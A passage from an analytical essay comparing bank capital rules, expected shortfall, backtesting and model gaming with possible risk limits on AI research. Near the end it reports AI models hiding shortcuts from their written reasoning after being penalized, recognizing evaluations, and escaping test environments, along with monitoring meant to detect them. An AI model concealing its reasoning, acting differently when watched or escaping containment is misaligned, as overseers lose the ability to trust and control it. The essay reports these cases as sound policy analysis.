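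where an exception day is one when the loss exceeds the 97.5 percent VaR. If the model is accurate, Z averages zero, and it becomes negative if losses are too frequent or too large.

Suppose a bank forecasts an ES of $10 million every day and has eight exceptions in a year, when it should expect about six. A count of exceptions ignores the size of the losses on those days, but Z depends on it. If the losses average $10 million, Z is 1 − 8/6.25 = −0.28, which could easily be bad luck. If they average $14 million, Z is −0.79. Acerbi and Székely calculated that an accurate model would produce a Z below about −0.7 only 5 percent of the time, unless the tail was very fat, so the bank would fail the test at the 5 percent level.

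### Why regulators still backtest VaR

Regulators adopted expected shortfall for calculating capital but kept value-at-risk (VaR) for backtesting. Under the final Basel rules, a bank still counts the days when its losses exceed its 99 percent VaR. Each trading desk does the same at both 97.5 and 99 percent, and loses permission to use its model if it has more than 30 such days in a year at 97.5 percent or more than 12 at 99 percent. These limits are lenient, since an accurate model would average about six such days a year at 97.5 percent and two or three at 99 percent.

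The simplest argument for this compromise is that counting exceptions is easy and requires few statistical assumptions. Also, the ES used for capital estimates losses over longer holding periods during market stress, so a year of ordinary daily results can't refute it. The Committee had faced a similar problem in 1996. Capital then depended on ten-day VaR, but the Committee tested one-day VaR because a bank's positions can change a great deal in ten days.

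Regulators adopted ES mainly to account for the size of losses beyond VaR, but counting exceptions doesn't check that size. The journalist Laurie Carver made this criticism in *Back-testing expected shortfall* when regulators said that testing VaR would be sufficient. Two models can give the same 97.5 and 99 percent VaR but very different estimates of the losses beyond them. Both would pass, although one might require far too little capital. Supervisors can consider the size of exceptions when they judge a model, as the Committee noted in 1996, but the penalties depend on how many there are.

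*Multinomial VaR backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2018) proposed counting exceptions at several confidence levels at once, since ES is an average of VaRs. With four evenly spaced levels, for example, a supervisor would test the VaR at 97.5, 98.125, 98.75 and 99.375 percent. This would catch many models that get the shape of the tail wrong. It still couldn't check the size of losses beyond the highest level, which would occur only once or twice a year if the model were accurate.

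### Adoption by December 2026

More than 14 years after the Committee proposed ES, the EU, the UK and the US have still not started using it to set banks' capital. The EU postponed its market-risk rules twice, and the European Commission says it had no power to postpone them again after the second time, in June 2025. *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes what it did instead in June 2026 to protect EU banks from requirements that their foreign competitors did not yet face. The rules will start on January 1, 2027, but for three years a multiplier will offset any increase in a bank's required capital. The European Parliament and national governments had up to six months to object.

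Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) called this a three-year delay, while the banking lobby group AFME (2026) welcomed it as a way to implement the rules on time without raising capital requirements. Banks will have to make the new calculations, but until 2030 the rules will have little effect on how much capital they need. The Commission is also preparing permanent changes. Wilkes's *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026) reported on December 3 that the Commission was still deciding what they would include.

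The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed to adopt the Basel version of ES. In July 2025 it also proposed delaying the rules for banks' own models until January 2028. American regulators published a new proposal in 2026 but set no deadline for it (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). The American rules give banks more reason to use their own models, and the PRA has since had difficulty matching them (Wilkes, 2026, *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*).

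Even where the new rules apply, a bank can avoid calculating ES by using the standardized approach, in which regulators set the risk weights. Bank of Montreal and UBS have both done so (Wood (2026), *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect that looser rules on models would persuade only a few more trading desks to use models (Wilkes (2026), *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). However, the Committee planned in 2013 to use ES when setting the standardized weights, so ES can affect these banks indirectly.

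The delays show how hard it is to tighten an international limit when each government worries that its own companies will lose ground to rivals. AI companies cite the same worry when they explain why they can't slow down alone.

### What AI research can and cannot borrow

The Committee's main objection to VaR and its distrust of banks' own models apply equally to a single probability cap on AI research. A board could multiply the applicants' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 3 before comparing it with the cap of 0.0005. Project D's estimate would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0003 and still pass, while a project with an estimate of 0.0002 would now fail. But there is no evidence that 3 is the right number for AI, and the extinction forecasts that Clancy compared differed by far more than a factor of 3.

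A better precedent may be the Basel rules for risks with too little price data to model. Banks can't include these risks in their expected shortfall and must hold separate capital against them, based on a stress scenario. Nearly every catastrophic risk from AI would also have too little data to model. A board could likewise assume a bad case whenever there is too little evidence to support an estimate, and require applicants to show why the real risk is lower.

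Backtesting would be much harder for an AI board to adopt. A bank gets about 250 results a year, in money, and can compare each with the previous day's forecast. An AI board might review a few dozen projects a year, and it aims never to observe a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is elicitable, because the board can reward honest forecasts by scoring them on their squared difference from the outcome, counted as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. Gneiting's problem with ES doesn't arise for rare all-or-nothing catastrophes either, because ES is then 40 times the expected loss. But as long as no catastrophe happens, the best score always goes to the assessor who put the risk at zero. The board could instead score assessors on smaller incidents, such as agents escaping a test environment, but someone who predicts those well may still be wrong about catastrophes.

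Banks also hold capital against their losses, but no company can hold capital against human extinction. When a bank loses more than its VaR, its shareholders absorb the loss, the supervisor may raise the multiplier, and the bank keeps operating, so regulators can accept a few exceptions a year. A bank that wants to take more risk can raise more capital, so the Basel rules make tail risk expensive without forbidding it. A limit on extinction risk has to work by refusing projects. The confidence levels of 97.5 and 99 percent don't help a board decide how small the chance of extinction must be, because regulators chose them for losses that banks are supposed to survive. For harms that money can repair, such as a cyberattack that costs other companies $1 billion, a regulator could follow the banking model more closely and require AI developers to hold capital or buy insurance.

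## How regulated firms game a risk measure

A bank whose required capital depends on a risk measure can save money by lowering the measure without lowering the risk. It can move its losses into outcomes that the measure leaves out, choose a model that gives a low figure, or report a figure it knows to be too low. Only the last is plainly dishonest, so a regulator who checks just for false reports will miss much of the gaming. A company seeking approval for AI research could do all three, and under a ratio rule it could also inflate the benefits.

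### Moving losses into the worst cases

A 99 percent VaR limit gives a trader no reason to care how bad the worst 1 percent of cases are. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out the best strategy for a trader with an ordinary dislike of risk who faces a VaR limit. The trader insures against moderate losses but leaves the worst cases uninsured, because protection against them costs the most. When a large loss comes, it is larger than it would have been without the limit.

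Suppose a trader holds the original position in the table below, and the bank then sets a 99 percent VaR limit of $10 million. Gains and losses are in millions of dollars.

| Market | Probability | Price today of $1 paid in that market | Original position | Position under the VaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | $0.84 | +5 | +5 |
| Downturn | 9% | $0.12 | −20 | −10 |
| Crash | 1% | $0.04 | −45 | −75 |

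To cut the position's VaR from $20 million to $10 million, the trader has to lose $10 million less in a downturn. An option that pays $10 million in a downturn costs $10 million × 0.12 = $1.2 million. The trader can raise that money by selling an option that pays $30 million in a crash, which sells for $30 million × 0.04 = $1.2 million. The VaR falls to $10 million, but the trader would now lose $75 million in a crash instead of $45 million. The trader's average profit also rises, from $2.25 million to $2.85 million, because buyers of crash protection pay four times its average payout.

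The effect may be milder in practice, since Basak and Shapiro's trader also gives up some gains in good markets to pay for the insurance. Their model also assumes that prices never jump. According to *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, the risk of jumps pushes an investor toward insuring against all large losses, which eases the problem.

An ES limit would catch the trade in the example, because the 97.5 percent ES rises from $30 million to $36 million even though the VaR halves. Basak and Shapiro proposed a related remedy, a limit on the expected loss below a chosen level of wealth, weighted by market prices. A trader under that limit loses less in the worst cases than one with no limit.

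An AI company could make a similar trade by reassigning its safety staff. The project in the earlier example had a 9.9 percent chance of an accident that loses 10 units and a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that loses 10,000. Suppose the board capped only the chance of losing 10 units or more, and the company moved engineers from protecting the model against theft to preventing ordinary accidents. If the chance of an accident fell to 4.9 percent and the chance of a catastrophe rose to 0.2 percent, the measured risk would drop from 10 percent to 5.1 percent, but the expected loss would almost double, from 10.99 to 20.49 units.

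### Traders and companies with capped losses

ES works less well on people who don't bear all the losses from a disaster. A trader who bankrupts a bank loses a job and a reputation, however many billions the bank has lost. The bank's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) proved that in many standard market models neither a VaR limit nor an ES limit restrains such a trader, who can do just as well with the limit as without it.

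The proof uses a simple bet that earns a fixed gain in nearly every case and loses a huge amount in a very rare one. Suppose the 97.5 percent ES may not exceed $10 million, and the trader wants to gain $100 million. If the disaster has probability α and costs D million dollars, the ES is

[α × D − (0.025 − α) × 100] / 0.025.

The gains in the rest of the worst 2.5 percent of cases partly offset the disaster. The trader can choose any α below 2.5 percent and set D so that the ES is exactly 10:

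| Chance of disaster | Gain otherwise ($ million) | Loss in the disaster ($ million) | 97.5% ES ($ million) | Chance × loss squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,650 | 10 | 7,023 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 27,400 | 10 | 75,076 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 274,900 | 10 | 755,700 |

The three bets are equally risky as measured by expected shortfall (ES). A trader with capped losses prefers the last one, because its disaster is the least likely and the trader loses the same amount however large the disaster is.

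The trader has no money of their own to put in, so funding any of these bets also requires buyers who will pay about 36 times the expected payout for protection against the disaster. In the standard model of option prices, that multiple grows without limit as the event gets rarer, so the trader can always find an event rare enough for buyers to pay that much. Real buyers might doubt that a bank could pay out $275 billion, so the result may not always hold in practice.

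Armstrong and Brigo recommend a limit under which larger losses count more than proportionally, and they show that such a limit does restrain the trader in reasonable markets. The last column of the table squares each loss before multiplying it by its probability, and the result rises about tenfold from one row to the next.

A regulator may also be able to restrain the trader by applying the limit repeatedly. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) points out that the earlier result concerns a limit applied once, and that the situation is very different when it applies throughout the investment's life. Banks recalculate their risk every day. A research board that approves a project once and doesn't review it again is closer to the one-time case, in which the limit fails.

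AI developers have limited liability too. Suppose the company behind Project C is worth 500 units. In a catastrophe, the world would lose 10,000 units but the company would lose only 500, so the company's expected loss is 0.5 units instead of 10. If the company redesigned the project to make a catastrophe ten times less likely but ten times worse, the expected loss to the world would still be 10 units, but the company's would fall to 0.05.

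The redesign would also bring Project C under the probability cap of 0.0005, because its chance of catastrophe would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. The project would still exceed the ES cap of 200, because its ES would remain 400. The board could add stricter probability caps for larger losses, but to remove the incentive to make disasters rarer and larger, those caps would have to fall by more than a factor of ten for each tenfold increase in loss.

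The comparison with a trader is weakest for human extinction, which would kill the company's staff and shareholders along with everyone else. They therefore have strong personal reasons to avoid it, though they would bear only a tiny part of the total loss. The comparison fits better for a disaster that bankrupts the company but leaves its executives alive, such as a cyberattack that does a trillion dollars of damage. Liability rules and compulsory insurance could make developers bear more of that cost.

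### Choosing a favorable model

In January 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, were breaching their VaR limit with a large portfolio of credit derivatives. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the change cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The traders then kept adding to their positions.

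Staff had argued that the old model overstated the risk. The bank's own investigation found that the new model ran on spreadsheets, with an employee copying data into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility the model used. The bank went back to the old model in May, and the trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

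An ES limit would probably not have prevented this, because the office would have calculated ES from the same faulty volatility estimate. A regulator may not need to prove bad faith, because even if the spreadsheet error was innocent, a bank over its limit has much less reason to look for mistakes in a model that brings it back under.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found the same tendency across a whole banking system. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate let them hold less capital. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the 45 banks that chose this approach reported estimates both for loans whose capital requirements depended on them and for loans whose requirements did not.

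This made it possible to compare two banks that had lent to the same firm in the same year. Both estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, so their estimates should have been similar. But the estimates used to set a bank's required capital were 22 to 29 percent lower. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. If the banks had used actual default rates for all the loans under the new approach, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76 percent. The banks charged higher interest on these loans than on the others, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

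When an existing loan moved to the new approach, the borrower's estimated chance of default did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have simply rewritten their estimates. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated the 2010 default rate by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud, and compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in it.

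Plosser and Santos (2018) found a similar pattern in the United States. In *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, they compared banks that shared the same loans, and the banks with less capital reported lower risk.

### Reporting too little risk

Backtesting can also reveal misreporting. An accurate VaR produces about the same number of exceptions whether the bank's portfolio is risky or safe, so a bank that has too many exceptions specifically when it needs to save capital may have underreported its risk.

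Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, applied this test to 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. But when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, after controlling for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers calculate that a bank with this much less equity reported a VaR about 20 percent too low, and so needed a fifth less capital for market risk.

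A bank's models might instead have failed at the same time as it lost money. To separate bad models from bad incentives, Begley and colleagues used the backtesting zones in the 1996 rule. A bank with four or more exceptions in the past three quarters could expect to end up in the yellow zone whatever it did, so it had less to lose from another exception. Banks with four to eight exceptions averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. This evidence is weaker because only 24 observations fell in the higher group and a bank with a bad model will keep having exceptions until it fixes the model. The link with equity is more convincing, and it remained when the researchers controlled for past exceptions.

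The banks may have done much of this through their choice of assumptions. When a bank had little equity, its reported VaR responded less to past market volatility. A supervisor can't easily tell from outside whether such a bank chose a convenient model or reported a number it didn't believe. To prove misreporting, the supervisor would need internal records showing that the bank's staff expected larger losses.

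A research board should be most suspicious of a low risk estimate when the company badly needs approval, perhaps because it is short of money or behind a rival.

### The output floor and its cost

Bank supervisors first tried to correct the models one by one. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed the models of the banks it supervises and made more than 5,000 findings. The review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of a bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight that is higher for riskier assets, and they determine how much capital the bank must hold. Large differences between banks' models remained after the review, according to *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026).

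Some differences in risk weights are legitimate, because banks own different assets. But a Basel Committee study found average risk weights for mortgage portfolios ranging from 5 percent to 80 percent. In another exercise, the Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same hypothetical loans to governments, banks and companies. The differences between their models could move a bank's reported capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a benchmark of 10 percent.

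In 2017 the Committee agreed on an output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from its own models. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its approved models and again with the regulators' standard weights. It must then use

the higher of its own total and 72.5 percent of the standard total.

In the Committee's example, a bank's own total is 76 and the standard total is 140. The floor is 0.725 × 140 = 101.5, so the bank must use that instead of 76. If it needs capital equal to 8 percent of the total, its requirement rises from 6.08 to 8.12. This is still less than the 11.2 required under the standard weights alone, so the bank still benefits from using its own models.

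The floor makes capital requirements less accurate. Suppose another bank also has a standard total of 140 but owns much safer loans, and its models correctly give a total of 50. It too must use 101.5, so both banks need the same capital despite the difference in risk. While the floor applies, neither bank can lower its capital requirement by replacing a loan with a safer one that has the same standard weight. The floor also encourages banks to give up their own models and use the standard approach, as Marco Folpmers notes in an article for GARP, an association of risk managers. This could weaken risk management, since Arnal and Lannoo point out that being allowed to use internal models gives banks a reason to maintain good systems for measuring risk.

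The EU is phasing in the floor, which is 55 percent in 2026 and will reach 72.5 percent in 2030. European banks are lobbying to soften it. American regulators left a general floor out of their March 2026 proposal. *US blows the floors off Basel III* describes this as abandoning a rule they had fought hard to include. But the proposal would also stop banks from using their own models for most credit and operational risks, which removes much of the need for a floor. Arnal and Lannoo are more worried about trading risk, where banks could keep their models and the standard figure would in some cases be a maximum instead of a minimum.

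An AI board could publish a table of standard risks and refuse to accept any estimate far below them. Suppose it assigned a standard chance of catastrophe of 0.001 to any project that runs research agents unsupervised. With a floor at 72.5 percent of the standard value, no applicant could report less than 0.000725 for such a project, so the probability cap of 0.0005 would block them all. This would block an applicant who understated the risk as 0.0002, but also a team whose containment really had reduced it to 0.0002, which would remove one of the team's reasons to build that containment.

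The floor is also only as reliable as the standard it uses. An AI board would be guessing at the values in its standard table, so it would need to let applicants challenge them with evidence that independent assessors had checked.

### Inflated benefits and relabeled research

A ratio rule is especially easy to game if the board gives credit for reducing other projects' risks. Project D has an expected benefit of 5 and an expected loss of 1, so it fails the ratio rule. Suppose its applicants claim that the findings will help lower Project B's chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.994 percent, a change too small for any reviewer to check. If the board credits Project D with removing 0.6 units of expected loss, its net loss falls to 0.4 and its ratio rises from 5 to 12.5.

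Applicants could therefore gain a lot by describing capability research as safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined language models' scores on standard tests into a single measure of general capability, then checked how closely the models' scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Many of the safety scores rose with capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could thus make a model more capable and present the result as progress on safety.

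Such progress may be real, since a more capable model may well give fewer false answers. But if the improvement would have come from ordinary capability work anyway, a board shouldn't count it as a special benefit of the project. The board could ask applicants to show that their method makes a model safer than equally capable models.

Later work found broader problems with benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. The review found weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. These weaknesses made the conclusions less reliable.

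Developers can also pick the best of many results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score contained independent random error, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. A board can prevent this by making applicants register their tests in advance and report every result.

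### Narrow threat lists, weak tests and convenient comparisons

Under a tail limit, leaving out a threat may be the easiest way to lower the measured risk. Suppose Project C's 0.001 chance of catastrophe consists of 0.0004 from agents escaping control, 0.0003 from thieves stealing the model and 0.0003 from staff misusing it. If the company lists only loss of control as a threat, the measured risk is 0.0004 and the project passes the cap of 0.0005. The EU's code of practice makes this harder by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But no list can include a danger that nobody has thought of. A company could also split a project into parts that each pass the cap.

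Weak testing can make a listed threat look smaller than it is. A model may fail a dangerous task because the testers gave it too little time, poor instructions or no tools. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways of improving a finished model and estimated that most raised benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A company that tested a model without such improvements could get a reassuring result, but someone who stole the model could soon add them and get it to do the dangerous task.

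When the board counts only the risk that a project adds, applicants can make that risk look smaller by choosing a riskier comparison. If the applicants for Project C argue that a rival will run similar agents anyway, with a 0.0007 chance of catastrophe, they can claim to add only 0.0003 and pass the cap. This claim holds only if their project would replace the rival's. The board should choose the comparison itself, for the same reason that it wouldn't let applicants choose the cap.

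AI models may also distort a risk measure without the company's help. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) reports that after developers accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts it described in its written reasoning, the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. A board could therefore receive an honest report of a well-run test and still learn little about how the model behaves outside the test.

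### Which rule is easier to game

The ratio rule is easier to game overall, because applicants can inflate the benefit as well as understate the risk. Leaving out a threat, testing weakly or choosing a convenient comparison makes a project more likely to pass under either the ratio rule or a tail limit.

Under a tail limit, the pressure to lower a risk estimate is greatest for projects just above the cap. Project C would pass the probability cap if its estimated risk were half as high. The extinction forecasts that Clancy compared differed by far more than a factor of two, so a company that could choose its own assessor might find an honest one whose estimate was low enough. Project B's estimate would have to fall by a factor of 20, which would be harder to defend but is still much less than the difference between those forecasts.

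Under the ratio rule, the researchers who propose a project have the most influence because they know the most about what it might achieve, whereas a tail limit gives more influence to whoever writes the threat list, runs the tests and picks the assessors. If the company does these jobs, the tail limit loses much of its advantage. A regulator can take over all three, but it would find it much harder to make its own forecast of the value of an untried research idea.

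## Rules that loosen in calm times and tighten after shocks

The risk a bank takes under a fixed limit can change a great deal. In calm markets the bank's models estimate less risk, so it can take larger positions. After a shock the estimates rise, and the bank has to cut back just when that does the most damage. Economists call this procyclicality, and it can happen even if nobody games the measure.

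### How a VaR limit forces banks to sell

Suppose a bank's VaR may not exceed its capital. The most it can hold is then

assets = capital / VaR per dollar of assets.

With capital of 10 and a VaR of 5 percent of assets, the bank can hold 200 in assets. If the VaR rises to 10 percent, it can hold only 100 and must sell half its assets, even if it has lost nothing.

In a real shock, the bank would also lose money. If prices fall by 2 percent while the VaR doubles, a bank holding assets of 200 loses 4, and its remaining capital of 6 supports assets of only 60. The loss of capital alone would have cut the limit to 120, and the higher VaR halves that. Samiri (2024) describes the same effect on lending, where a bank under a VaR limit may cut credit by more than its loss of equity alone would require.

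The table compares this bank with one that assumed a VaR of 10 percent all along.

| | VaR from recent prices | VaR always set at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the shock | 200 | 100 |
| Assets after a 2% fall in prices | 196 | 98 |
| Capital left | 6 | 8 |
| Most it can now hold | 60 | 80 |
| Assets it must sell | 136 | 18 |

Other banks with similar models have to sell at the same time. Their sales lower prices and make markets more volatile, which reduces everyone's capital and raises everyone's VaR again. If prices fell another 2 percent before the first bank could sell anything, its capital would drop to about 2 and it could hold only about 21.

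Expected shortfall (ES) has the same problem when banks calculate it from recent prices. If losses follow a bell curve, ES doubles when volatility doubles, just as VaR does.

Backtesting penalties can make the cycle worse, because a shock also produces exceptions, and under the 1996 rule exceptions raise the multiplier on a bank's VaR. When markets fell in March 2020, the European Central Bank compensated by temporarily lowering another part of the multiplier for the banks it supervises.

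### Evidence from Wall Street

*Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) tested whether eight large American banks, including Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers and JPMorgan Chase, behaved this way. Leverage is a firm's assets divided by its equity, so if a bank always keeps its VaR equal to its equity, its leverage is 1 divided by its VaR per dollar of assets.

From 2001 to early 2007, the banks' value-at-risk (VaR) per dollar of assets was stable. In the crisis it rose by more than five times its earlier standard deviation. The banks kept their measured risk in line with their equity by shrinking their balance sheets. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, their leverage fell by more than five standard deviations, while the ratio of VaR to equity barely changed.

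A strict VaR rule fits less well over the whole period. Among the five investment banks in the group, a doubling of VaR per dollar went with a fall in leverage of roughly a quarter, while the rule predicts a fall of half. The relationship was close to the prediction only during the crisis. Because banks calculate VaR from past data, reported VaR peaked in June 2009, about six months after the volatility implied by option prices. Most of the fall in leverage came before that peak, so reported VaR can't be the whole explanation.

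In Adrian and Shin's model, the pattern arises even without regulation. A bank's creditors impose a VaR limit themselves by refusing to lend beyond the point where the bank's chance of failure reaches a fixed level. An AI company's insurers or lenders might likewise impose a limit that loosens in quiet periods, whatever the government does.

### Whether the limit itself creates risk

In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), Jon Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and five other academics warned of this problem before the crisis. They argued that regulators treated market risk as if it came from outside the financial system, like the weather, when much of it comes from how banks react to one another. A VaR limit makes different banks react in the same way, so it could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen.

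Danielsson and Shin later compared this in *Endogenous Risk* (2003) to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so much when it opened in 2000 that it closed two days later. When the bridge moved, pedestrians adjusted their steps together, which made it sway more. An engineer who assumed that people walk independently would have put the chance of them stepping together close to zero.

The argument convincingly explains the selling, but it doesn't show that banks would be safer without a limit. A bank with no limit might have held 400 before the shock instead of 200. If creditors impose much the same rule, as Adrian and Shin suggest, abolishing the official limit would leave most of the cycle in place. The argument better supports changing how the limit responds to recent data than abolishing the limit.

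### Stressed calibration and countercyclical buffers

One remedy is to measure risk as if markets were always in crisis. Regulators added a stressed VaR in 2009, and the current Basel rules base ES on the 12 months since 2007 that would have been worst for the bank's present portfolio. Many assets have no prices going back that far, so the bank calculates the stressed ES with a reduced set of risk factors, such as interest rates and share indexes, and scales it up:

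ES = stressed ES, reduced set × (current ES, full set / current ES, reduced set).

If the stressed figure is 80 and the two current figures are 30 and 25, the ES is 80 × 30/25 = 96. The ratio of the current figures may not be less than 1. Current volatility affects both of them about equally and mostly cancels out, so a calm year barely lowers the ES. Danielsson summarizes the rule more simply as using the larger of the current and the stressed ES.

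The bank in the right-hand column of the table was in effect using a stressed figure. Its sales were smaller, but it held only half as much in good times. The protection also fails when a shock is worse than any in the record.

Another remedy is to make banks build up capital in good times and let them draw on it in bad ones. Basel III, the package of rules that followed the crisis, lets national regulators require extra capital when lending grows unusually fast and lift the requirement in a downturn. The requirement can be up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, though regulators may choose to set it higher. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut its requirement from 1 percent to zero so that banks could keep lending.

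Spain had used a similar rule, called dynamic provisioning, since 2000. Suppose a bank loses an average of 10 a year on its loans over the business cycle. In a good year it loses only 4, so it puts 6 into a reserve. In a bad year it loses 25 and takes 15 out of the reserve. Loan losses therefore reduce its profits by 10 in both years, as long as the reserve lasts. The actual formula also made banks set aside more when their lending grew.

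Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues studied the results in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (2017), using records of individual loans. They compared banks that lent to the same firm, which separates a bank's willingness to lend from the firm's need for money. In the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer increased credit to firms by 9 percentage points and their employment by 6. In good times, the rule restrained the boom less than its designers might have hoped, because firms could borrow from banks it affected less.

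The reserves were still far too small for the collapse of the Spanish property market. In 2012 and 2013 Spain borrowed about €41 billion from the euro area's rescue fund to support its banks. Spain had also loosened the formula slightly in 2005, in the middle of the boom. The evidence therefore supports using buffers to soften a crisis, but not to prevent one.

### The same cycle in AI research

A research board could produce a similar cycle with a probability cap. Suppose it applies the cap of 0.0005 to all the research agents a company runs in a year, and its assessors estimate the risk from each group of agents at 0.0001. The company can then run five groups. If the assessors halve their estimate after a quiet year, the company can run ten. If they raise it to 0.00025 after an incident, the company can run only two.

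A ratio rule could swing further, because estimated benefits may also rise with enthusiasm and investment. Project D, the study of a dangerous capability, fails the threshold of 10 with a ratio of 5. If a boom doubled the estimated benefit and a quiet year halved the estimated loss, its ratio would rise to 20. If an incident then left the estimated benefit at half its original value and the estimated loss at twice its original value, the ratio would drop to 1.25. But an incident can also make safety research look more valuable, and unlike a tail limit, a ratio rule can take that into account.

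In banking, the worst damage happens when rules tighten and everyone sells at once. Nothing quite like this happens when AI companies pause their experiments, because one company's pause doesn't make another's agents more likely to escape. A long pause could still delay useful safety work.

Loosening limits in calm times is more dangerous in AI than in banking. A bank that took too much risk in a boom can eventually sell the assets, but a company that trained a much stronger model during a quiet year still has the model after an incident. The company has already taken the risk of that step up in capability, so a stricter limit can only control what it does next.

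### How competition has loosened developers' rules

AI developers have loosened their safety policies, but mostly because of competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

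This differs from the banking cycle because the trigger is greater danger rather than calm. But it could also lead companies to loosen their safeguards together. If every developer adopted the clause, safeguards across the industry could fall to just above those of the least careful company. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

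Anthropic also gave competition as its reason for the February 2026 revision of its scaling policy, which dropped the commitment to limit its own risks whatever its competitors did. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic loosened the rule in anticipation of a situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while others go ahead without strong protections. It says in the current policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

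Anthropic may also have revised its policy because some of the rules were badly designed, which would be a good reason to change it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the revision described pushing for it for about a year, partly to remove requirements that seemed to distort the company's safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the result as giving up hard barriers in favor of deciding that the benefits exceed the risks. On that reading, Anthropic replaced something like a tail limit with something like a ratio rule.

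The new policy also links Anthropic's caution to its rivals'. If the company has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own work until it has done so. This promise could spread good practice, but it constrains Anthropic least when the rest of the industry is careless.

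An older change comes closer to the banking pattern, because Anthropic lowered its estimate of a danger as it gained experience. In October 2024 it stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that reached a certain level of ability to operate and copy themselves autonomously, because it had concluded that models at that level didn't need them. It also extended the period in which a finished model could be improved before a full reassessment from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. But Anthropic didn't cite a lack of accidents as the reason for its lower estimate, and the same revision added a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

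### Pauses after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI tightened its controls twice in 2026 after its models escaped from test environments, first after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company also introduced monitoring designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

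OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level needs extra safeguards during development, so the company might have had to slow down even without the attack. Liu quotes online skeptics who suspected the slowdown was marketing or an excuse for disappointing training runs, and notes that outsiders can't easily tell whether they are right.

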